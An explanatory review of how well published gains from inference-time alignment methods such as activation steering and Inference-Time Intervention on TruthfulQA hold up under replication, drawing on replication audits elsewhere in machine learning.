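# How much of the reported progress in inference-time alignment survives replication

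## What inference-time alignment methods do and how their gains are scored

Inference-time alignment methods change how a trained language model behaves while it generates text, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers more often change behaviour through further training, either by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. This requires data and computing power, and it produces a new model. An inference-time method intervenes in the computation as it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and a user can adjust its strength or turn it off for each request.

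Researchers have used inference-time alignment methods to target truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and have reported large gains since 2023. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on representation engineering, the wider field to which most of these methods belong. It is hard to establish whether the gains replicate because each gain is a difference between two scores, and both scores depend on which questions the researchers used, who graded the answers and how the researchers chose their settings.

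### Inside the model

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model used in much of the early work, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

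Within a layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

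An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Anyone with the model's weights can read its activations and change them before the next layer uses them. Steering assumes that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that pushing activations along that direction strengthens the concept. This is at best an approximation. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found a direction in one attention head that separated true from false answers, then found that a second direction at right angles to it also did better than chance.

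### The steering recipe

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, shows the common recipe in its plainest form. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, began with two-option questions about a behaviour. One question, on willingness to accept correction, was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the activation at that final letter in a given layer, subtracted one from the other and averaged over all the questions. Whatever the two copies share cancels out. What remains is the steering vector:

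v = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

During generation they added this vector, times a multiplier, to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation without steering, h′ is the activation with steering, and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

In a toy model with two-number activations, two honest answers give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 2), and two dishonest ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (2, 1). The model outputs "No" when the first number exceeds the second and "Yes" otherwise. A new prompt gives the activation (0, 2), so the unsteered answer is "Yes". With α = 1, the activation becomes (2, 3) and the answer is still "Yes". With α = 3, it becomes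 (6, 5) and the answer changes to "No". With α = 10, it becomes (20, 12), which is far from any activation in the examples, and nobody can predict what a real model would do there.

Steering can also be too weak or too strong in real models. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, in a simplified model, the probability of most words tied to the target concept rises to a peak and then falls as α grows. The peak occurs at a different α for different prompts, so no single strength suits every input. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the generated text worse. An intervention's capability cost is the drop in performance it causes on unrelated tasks.

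Steering also requires choosing a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs for each combination of behaviour and model.

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from Li and colleagues, shifts only the attention heads in which a simple classifier best tells true answers from false ones. Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa) adjusts the next-token scores instead of adding a vector. It compares a late layer's scores with an earlier layer's and favours tokens whose scores have risen in between.

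### TruthfulQA and its scores

The standard test for truthfulness methods is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. Typical questions are what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot or smash a mirror. Training on human text rewards a model for repeating popular mistakes, and among the models of 2021, larger ones generally repeated them more often. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions adversarially, by trying candidates on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They then used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not filter.

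Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. In the multiple-choice form, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, without having the model write anything. They derive up to three scores from these probabilities, which *CHAIR* (2025) defines most clearly. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores above every false one. MC2 is the share of the probability that falls on true answers. MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false answer, averaged over questions.

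Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 to a question's two true answers, and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 to its three false ones. The question counts as a success on MC1 because the most probable answer is true. Its MC2 is 0.40, the total probability of the true answers. Its MC3 is 0.5 because only one of the two true answers is more probable than every false one. Other papers define these metrics differently. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers are together more probable than the false ones, and MC3 as the proportion on which every true answer is more probable than every false one. Under those definitions, the same question scores zero on both MC2 and MC3.

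Another weakness of MC2 is that it depends on the scale of the answer scores, which matters for methods that replace the model's probabilities with their own scores. Doubling every log-probability in the example raises MC2 from 0.40 to 0.44 without changing the order of the answers. *CHAIR* multiplies its answer scores by 300 before computing MC2, a factor that has no effect on MC1 or MC3.

The multiple-choice test can also be gamed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They think the older results are probably still valid, partly because nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the original five or six, so the extra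 options were apparently not giving the answer away. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a guess succeeds half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six. A better defence of the older results is that the original procedure scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options and pick the odd one out.

For steering, the wording of TruthfulQA's answers is the bigger worry. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, but not the question. On the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. A steering vector built from these answers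 could therefore encode a tendency to start with "No" as well as any information about truth. The two are hard to separate, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because "no" is often the correct reply to a question about a misconception.

Lin and colleagues intended open-ended generation, in which the model writes its own answer, as the main task. Graders mark whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would score 100% for truth. Graders mark informativeness to catch such replies. The best model of 2021 gave true answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

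The share of answers that are both true and informative is the truthful-and-informative score. Li and colleagues, and later papers such as *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), report a different quantity, often written True*Info. Li and colleagues describe it as the product of the two rates. The product can mislead. Imagine 100 questions on which steering turns 30 false answers and 5 good ones into "I have no comment":

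| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 35 | 30 |
| False but informative | 60 | 30 |
| "I have no comment" | 5 | 40 |
| Truth rate | 40% | 70% |
| Informativeness rate | 95% | 60% |
| Truthful-and-informative score | 35% | 30% |
| Product of the two rates | 38% | 42% |

A method can raise the truth rate by 30 points, and the product of the truth and informativeness rates by 4, while giving users fewer answers that are both true and informative. If every uninformative answer is true, the product exceeds the share of answers that are both (the joint share) by (1 − truth rate) × (1 − informativeness rate), so it overstates that share most when both rates are low. Under that assumption, the product for the best model of 2021 would have been about 37%, while the joint share was 21%. As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength, LLaMA-7B answered more questions with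 "I have no comment", which is true but uninformative.

Human grading is expensive, so most papers use a language model to score the answers, called a judge model. The original, GPT-judge, is a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on human verdicts, and it agreed with human graders on truth 90–96% of the time. Li and colleagues checked it on answers with and without ITI and found that it slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness, but didn't favour either method. This matters because an error that raises both scores equally doesn't change the measured gain, while a judge that gave higher scores to the steered model's style would produce a gain even if the answers were no better.

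### What the steered score has to beat

Papers usually compare the steered model with an unsteered baseline, which is the same model on the same questions with α set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding and runs the α = 0 baseline through the same software as the steered runs, so any difference in the text comes from the steering. Taking a baseline from another paper is riskier. Li and colleagues measured unsteered LLaMA-7B at 25.7% on the multiple-choice test, while *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reports 23.6% on MC1 for the same model, and a difference of two points is enough to make a method with a small effect look useful.

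Held-out data are examples used neither to build a method nor to choose its settings. Hundia and colleagues built their multiple-choice vectors from 300 examples per behaviour, chose the layer and strength on 50 others, and reported accuracy on another 50. Panickssery and colleagues built their vector without their 50 test questions, but tried every layer on those questions to find the best one. This probably biased their results only slightly, since the effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours. If they had instead chosen among 110 combinations of layer and strength, with each question worth two points, the best score would depend much more on luck. The problem is more serious with TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues released purely as a test, asking that nobody tune prompts or settings on it. Methods that learn a truthful direction from some of its questions have to be tested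 on the rest.

Any push of the same size as the steering vector might also have moved the score. To test for this, researchers apply a matched control, which is a random or scrambled direction with the same force as the steering vector. On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues got a True*Info of 30.5% unsteered, 31.2% with a random direction at α = 20, and 42.3% with the learned direction at the same α. This is good evidence that the direction matters, though the match was loose. They measured α in standard deviations of the activations along each direction, and the random push changed the model's next-token probabilities by only 0.02 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.27 for the learned one.

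### What a re-test can refute

Researchers use "replication" loosely, and some swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if another team obtains it with the same setup, and replicable if another team obtains it with a different setup. In the broad sense, a replication is any new test of a reported result, and what it can refute depends on what the new team changed.

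Re-running the original code on the original model can show that the published number is wrong because of a bug, an unreported setting or a lucky random seed. Getting the same number is weaker evidence that it is right, because re-running flawed code repeats the flaw. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes a study that claimed to detect suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. Outsiders found the error only when they examined the analysis itself and saw that information from the test data had shaped the classifier. The journal paper was retracted.

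Repeating a method on new models tests whether the finding is general. A steering method that fails on a 2026 model may still have worked as reported on LLaMA-7B. The new team also has to search again for a layer and a strength, and the method may fail because they searched badly. For steering, then, Desai and colleagues go too far when they rank this evidence above a re-run and let it prevail when the two conflict.

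Re-scoring keeps the model's answers and changes only the grading, using a new judge model, human graders or a different formula. This makes it the tightest comparison available, and it can show that a higher score did not mean more truthful answers. In the toy example above, replacing the product with the joint share turns a 4-point gain into a 5-point loss. Re-scoring cannot show whether the method would produce the same answers if it were run again.

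A stronger baseline can make a method look less useful without changing its measured effect. The obvious baseline is a written instruction, which takes almost no effort. In one test by Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 13B Chat gave a probability of 0.49 to answers preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The steering vector raised this to 0.66. A system prompt asking for the behaviour raised it to 0.81 without steering, and the two together reached 0.94. The vector worked, and it added to the effect of the prompt, but the prompt was the better choice if only one could be used.

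Early papers reported large gains. Li and colleagues reported that ITI raised the True*Info of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%, and *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* reports in a table that DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 23.6% to 32.0%. Panickssery and colleagues reported that CAA could shift all seven behaviours they tried, in written answers as well as multiple choice, with little effect on general knowledge. By 2025, Wehner and colleagues concluded from published comparisons that the wider class of methods tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, with little loss of capability. There was already reason to doubt that the loss was small. In the same table as the DoLa result, ITI lowers LLaMA-7B's score on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, a test of whether a model prefers factual statements to altered ones,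 from 58.6 to 43.8.

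## Earlier replication audits in machine learning

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have re-tested groups of published methods under the same conditions. Their audits show how much reported gains can shrink and why, and most of the causes could also affect steering papers. The counts of surviving results are hard to compare because some auditors count the published numbers they could reproduce, while others count the methods that still beat a well-tuned simple baseline.

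### Audits from 2017 to 2020

Recommender systems predict which items a user will want next. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural-network methods from four conference series between 2015 and 2018. They asked the authors for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce 7 of the 18. They kept the original evaluation procedure and best settings for those 7, and compared them with carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked. Six of the 7 often lost to the simple methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but didn't consistently beat a tuned linear model. In one dataset, a neural method put the right item in its top five 42% of the time, while a list of the most popular items, identical for every user, did so 54% of the time.

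The other 11 papers lacked usable code or data, so their accuracy is untested. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) later reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible methods it covered.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-trained 14 methods on the same network. They gave each method 50 rounds of automatic search for its settings, kept the test images out of that search, and averaged the results of ten final runs. Under these conditions, newer methods were hardly more accurate than older ones. On bird photographs,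 the first image retrieved using the contrastive loss showed the right species 68.1% of the time, more often than with any of the other 13 methods. On cars and household products, the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points, a real improvement but much smaller than the claimed doubling.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings for each kind on each of four image sets, then re-trained each kind 50 times with its best settings. They found no evidence that any kind consistently outperformed the "non-saturating" version from the original 2014 paper. Their own figures support a milder conclusion, because one newer kind, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the 2014 version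 on all four sets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8, on a measure where lower is better) and large on photographs of faces (41.3 against 55.0).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) measured how much scores vary when the method stays the same, rather than counting surviving results. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The researchers trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The averages of two groups of five runs differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if the groups came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one such result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often. Differences in code had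 a larger effect. With the same settings, three published implementations of TRPO reached average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

### Audits since 2025

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested small language models that other groups had trained to solve mathematics problems. They ran every model through the same evaluation software on the same type of hardware, with ten random seeds on the three smallest benchmarks and three seeds on the other three. Ten of the models were small versions of DeepSeek-R1 that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. Only one of the ten, DeepScaleR, improved robustly. It scored 37.0% on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 28.7% for its starting model, and 30.3% against 22.3% on the 2025 questions. The developers of another family, OpenRS, had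 reported gains of 10–15%, but in the re-test its three models scored only 0.2 to 2.6 points above their starting model on the 2024 questions.

The count of one in ten is harsh. The developers of two of the ten models had trained them mainly to give shorter answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that a third model, FastCuRL, had overfitted to the older benchmarks, yet it outscored DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models, a different kind of training, held up well, and its gains carried over to new questions. One model trained this way, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning.

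Reported gains in training speed were also smaller when retested, though they did not disappear. Developers of new optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, had claimed speeds 1.4 to 2 times that of the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care on models of four sizes. No alternative exceeded 1.4 times AdamW's speed, and on the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

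*Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) examined methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Podstawski ran low-compute baselines on the same data but did not re-run the published methods. One baseline, which classifies each item by its word frequencies and then adjusts the result using its neighbours, came within 3 points of the best published result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. The published result was still higher by a statistically significant margin on 12 of the 22 tasks where a test was possible.

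The audit closest to truthfulness steering, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), tested five methods that train models to make fewer false statements. None reproduced in full in its original setting. The paper then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on four datasets. Without this training, the model answered 41.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. Three methods stayed within two points of that, and the other two lost about 18 and 25 points. The only significant gains on any dataset were a very small one on biographies and another that came from a model answering in a word or a single sentence.

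These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they look, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with smaller training budgets than the original papers. They gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. They also found that the published FactAlign checkpoint improved on its base model in the original setting, while their retrained version did not improve on it after training without part of the data.

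### Why reported gains shrink

Most of these audits found weak baselines. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the contrastive loss to a 2016 paper whose code used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Later authors copied the numbers instead of running the method. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed, as much as many new optimisers had claimed. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. The review found that 60 of the papers under-reported how well the numerical methods perform.

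Even when researchers tune both their own method and the baseline, they may tune their own harder. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, has dozens of variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods and concluded that badly chosen learning rates had created a false impression of progress, since plain LoRA frequently matched or beat the variants. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments. Giving both methods identical settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings differ between methods. A steering paper that searches 110 combinations of layer and strength and compares the best one with a single hastily written prompt has the same flaw of uneven tuning.

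Searching many settings also produces gains by luck if researchers choose the winner on the test set. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of a method that has no effect at all. The true gain of every setting is zero, but each measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly the sampling error of a percentage score on 280 questions. A single setting shows a gain of zero on average. The best of 20 does not:

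expected best gain = 3 × (average maximum of 20 standard normal draws) ≈ 3 × 1.87 ≈ 5.6 points

There is a 97% chance that at least one setting shows a gain of more than 3 points. With 5 settings the expected best gain is 3.5 points, and with 110 it is about 7.6. If the team measures the winning setting again on held-out data, the expected gain is zero.

Choosing the best settings on test data usually inflates scores by less than it would if each setting's errors were independent, because settings tested on the same questions share much of their error. Podstawski measured the inflation by reconstructing how one paper had chosen its settings on test data. The choice raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by at most 0.91, with each setting averaged over ten seeds. The inflation is greatest when the test is small, each setting gets one run and the settings behave very differently. Musgrave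 and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers had no separate validation data, so researchers chose settings directly on the test set.

With too few random seeds, chance affects a comparison even when nobody looks for lucky results. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the reinforcement-learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. On the 30-question AIME, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and the starting model's score in the re-test had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds. Greedy decoding removes most of this randomness from steering experiments, but the results still depend on the choice of test questions and of examples used to build the steering vector.

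Comparing results from different evaluation code can introduce differences unrelated to the method. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model through two standard evaluation programs with the same seeds and hardware type, and it scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Another model got the same score from both. Podstawski's comparison includes two papers that report accuracies of 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method on the same data split, a gap probably caused by different configurations. For truthfulness, the choice of judge matters as much. When Amatya and colleagues replaced the judge model, up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA answers changed, although the two large losses remained.

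### What a smaller gain or a failed re-run can mean

Averaging these counts would not give a valid general survival rate, because they measure different things and auditors tend to pick fields where they already suspect a problem.

A gain can shrink on replication and still be real. Suppose every setting in the example above had a true gain of 4 points. On average, the best of 20 would then show 9.6 points and an independent re-test would show 4, so more than half of the reported gain would disappear even though the method worked. Small remaining gains can also be worth having, since a training run that is 1.1 times as fast needs about 9% less data to reach the same result.

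A statistically insignificant gain may still be real. With ten seeds per model and standard deviations near 5 points, as on the AIME, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a true gain of 2 or 3 points would usually go undetected.

Re-tests can fail because of the replicator's choices. In Musgrave and colleagues' comparison, FastAP was among the worst methods on bird photographs when they trained it on 32 images at a time, but it caught up with the others at 256. Wen and colleagues disagree with another audit from the same period about which optimisers are fastest, and attribute the disagreement largely to the other team's smaller batches and less thorough tuning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reduced this risk by using the original authors' code and settings. That approach works only when the re-test also keeps the original data.

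A successful re-run can also be misleading. Amatya and colleagues tested the published checkpoint of KnowRL, one of the five factuality methods, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, slightly more than the original paper reported. But the model declined to answer most questions and the metric did not count refusals, so the higher score did not show an increase in factual knowledge.

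Critics also make plain coding errors. Petkar and colleagues argued in 2026 that Cora, a standard dataset of linked research papers, was a poor test of language models because models that read only the text reached only about 29% accuracy. Podstawski found that their published code takes the texts from one file and the labels from another that lists the papers in a different order, so most papers get the wrong label. In Podstawski's reconstruction, a simple text classifier scored 29.1% with the mismatched labels and 80.9% with the correct ones. It is unclear whether this code produced the published figure.

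## Inference-Time Intervention on TruthfulQA

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is an early truthfulness method and a standard baseline for later ones. Its best-known result is Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures are True*Info scores, although Li and colleagues present them as truthfulness in their abstract. The truth rate alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. When another team ran ITI on Alpaca in 2025, True*Info rose from 30.4% to 37.7%, a gain of 7 points compared with 33 in the original.

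### How ITI works

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers for every token. ITI edits the outputs of only a few of these 1,024 heads.

To find heads whose outputs distinguish true answers from false ones, Li and colleagues paired each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers. They ran all 5,918 pairs through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the head's 128 output values and converts it into a probability that the answer is true. They used four-fifths of the data for training and measured accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83%.

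LLaMA-7B gave true answers only about 30% of the time, but probes trained on its activations told true answers from false ones more accurately. Li and colleagues suggested that the model therefore represents more of the truth than it expresses. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the probes may also have picked up on wording, as Namjoo and colleagues' surface-feature classifier did.

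Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top K. For each of these heads they subtracted the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the head's "truthful" direction, θ. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. During generation, ITI changes the output z of each selected head to

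z′ = z + ασθ

and leaves the other heads alone. ITI repeats the same shift for every new token. Multiplying by σ lets one value of α suit heads whose outputs differ in scale: at α = 15, a head with σ = 0.2 moves by 3 units, and a head with σ = 0.05 moves by 0.75.

Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15, which means a shift of 15 standard deviations. If the best head's outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, one for true answers and one for false, an accuracy of 83% implies that their centres are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. ITI therefore shifts the output by roughly ten times the distance between the average false answer and the average true one. The model probably stays coherent because the shift affects fewer than 5% of its heads.

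The mean difference was a better steering direction than the probe weights. On LLaMA-7B, True*Info was 42.3% with the mean difference and 34.8% with the probe weights, each at its best strength. The direction that best classifies answers is evidently not the one that changes them most. A random direction barely changed the score.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* that ITI's heads are spread over many layers. A shift in an early layer changes what later layers receive, yet ITI computes the later directions from the unshifted model. The worry is reasonable, but their own experiment suggests it matters little. When they applied ITI's shift to heads from a single layer, which their rival method had selected, LLaMA-7B's True*Info was 26.9%, against 26.5% with ITI's usual heads.

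### The 2023 results

Li and colleagues compared ITI with two other ways of using a small amount of data (5% of the TruthfulQA questions). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the answers, and they used few-shot prompting, which places example questions and answers in the prompt.

| LLaMA-7B | True*Info | Truth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% |
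| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Few-shot prompting alone therefore beat ITI alone by 6 points. The two truth rates were almost equal, but ITI produced more uninformative answers. Adding ITI to the prompt raised True*Info by 1.9 points, which is close to the sampling error of a single score on 817 questions. ITI clearly beat fine-tuning, but fine-tuning usually needs more data than 5% of TruthfulQA, which is only about 40 questions.

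The Alpaca comparison had no few-shot baseline, so we cannot tell from the 2023 figures how much of the 33-point gain few-shot prompting would have achieved. The gain did not, however, come from the way True*Info combines the rates of true and informative answers. With ITI, Alpaca gave true answers 66.6% of the time and informative answers about 98% of the time, so at least 64% of its answers were both. Without ITI, at most 32.7% were both.

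Informativeness fell more in Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, from about 93% to 84%. Its truth rate rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, and True*Info rose from 51.5% to 74.0%.

The same trade-off appeared when Li and colleagues increased the intervention strength, α. True*Info rose and then fell, because the loss of informativeness eventually outweighed the gain in truthfulness. The best α depends on how much a user minds evasive answers, and True*Info is only one way to weigh truthfulness against informativeness.

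Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions learned from TruthfulQA helped on other benchmarks. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question and checked whether LLaMA-7B gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it rose from 35.7% to 40.1%.

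These gains are good evidence that ITI did more than fit TruthfulQA, since the questions came from elsewhere and had not been chosen to mislead models. But they are much smaller than the gain on Alpaca, and all three tests scored the model on given answers instead of its own writing. The loss of almost 15 points on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, mentioned earlier, is evidence against a general improvement. ITI's general effect on factual accuracy is probably small and varies between tests.

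### Training and testing on one benchmark

ITI uses TruthfulQA to determine its heads, directions and settings. Because it learns from half of the questions, it has an advantage over methods that don't use any of them, so their scores are not directly comparable.

To keep the training questions out of the test, Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation for Alpaca and Vicuna. They learned the heads and directions from one half of the questions and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Jiang, So and colleagues (2025) followed the same design in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, with 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing.

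Testing the directions on the half of the questions not used to fit them guards against overfitting. The 48 directions contain 6,144 numbers in total, enough to encode a lot of accidental detail about a few hundred questions. Directions that contained only such detail would fail on the other half.

Cross-validation does not protect against response biases that raise scores across the whole benchmark. The same people wrote both halves for the same purpose, and in both, the popular answer is often wrong and true answers are more likely to begin with a negation. Making the model more sceptical in general would raise its score on each half even if it became no better at telling true from false. Detecting this would require many questions whose popular answer is correct, and TruthfulQA is a poor source of those.

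Another gap is that Li and colleagues chose α and K using a small random sample of TruthfulQA questions, which then reappeared in the cross-validation tests. The resulting bias should be slight because they tuned only two numbers. Results also followed a smooth curve with a single peak, so the best setting is less likely to have come out on top by chance than the best of 20 unrelated settings.

The judge model is a more serious concern. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge on TruthfulQA's questions, using the reference answers and human verdicts on earlier models' answers. ITI pushes a model towards those same reference answers. If GPT-judge had learned to associate their cautious style with truth, it would have overrated the steered answers, and cross-validation would not have revealed the problem. Lin and colleagues tested the judge on model families excluded from its training data, and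 it ranked the models within each family in the same order as human graders, but none of those models were steered. Li and colleagues checked the judge on steered answers and found no bias towards steered or unsteered answers. This is stronger evidence, although it comes from the team that developed ITI.

### How abstention moves the score

Some of TruthfulQA's true reference answers are refusals to comment, so ITI's directions partly point towards abstaining. To measure how much this matters, a small 2025 project used the original code to vary the weight of the "I don't know" answers in the average of true answers, and compared the results on the same 790 questions. At the ordinary weight of 1, the steered model gave true and informative answers to 407 questions (51.5%).

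When the weight was set to zero, which removes abstentions from the direction, that share fell by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +0.3). The share of informative but false answers changed by only 0.1 points. ITI's effect evidently does not depend on the abstentions among its training examples.

With the weight set to 10, the model gave fewer false answers:

| Change from weight 1 to weight 10 | Questions gained | Questions lost | Net change |
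|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 63 | 72 | −9 |
| False but informative | 19 | 40 | −21 |

The share of informative falsehoods fell by 2.7 points, a statistically significant drop. The share of true and informative answers also fell, by 1.1 points, but that change was not significant. The model therefore gave 30 more uninformative answers. If all 30 were abstentions that count as true, the truth rate rose by 2.7 points. A developer of a medical chatbot might welcome fewer informative falsehoods even if it meant losing a few true and informative answers.

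The project compared versions of ITI only with one another, so it provides no new estimate of the gain over an unsteered model. It also varied the steering direction but not the strength, α. A larger α might produce abstentions even when the direction contains none, because steering that makes every confident claim less likely leaves "I have no comment" as the most probable reply.

### The loss of the original judge

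Researchers can no longer score new answers with GPT-judge, the model that scored answers for the 2023 results. Lin and colleagues built it on Curie, OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down Curie on 4 January 2024, along with every model that customers had fine-tuned through the same service.

Li and colleagues' code repository now tells users to fine-tune a judge from davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. But OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for davinci-002 on 28 October 2024 and scheduled existing fine-tuned copies to shut down on 23 October 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns.

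Researchers have replaced the judge in different ways. *TruthFlow* (2025) describes giving GPT-4 the correct and incorrect reference answers and asking for a verdict. A developer called 3244we released a judge built on Llama 3 8B with downloadable weights, so no company can withdraw it from people who have a copy. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared several such judges with human graders. One based on Llama 2 7B had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 in English and 0.20 in Basque (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

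Scores can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) re-scored stored answers with three judge models, and the scores for greedy decoding differed by up to 24 points. A new method's score of, say, 70% under a new judge therefore cannot be compared with ITI's 65.1% from 2023.

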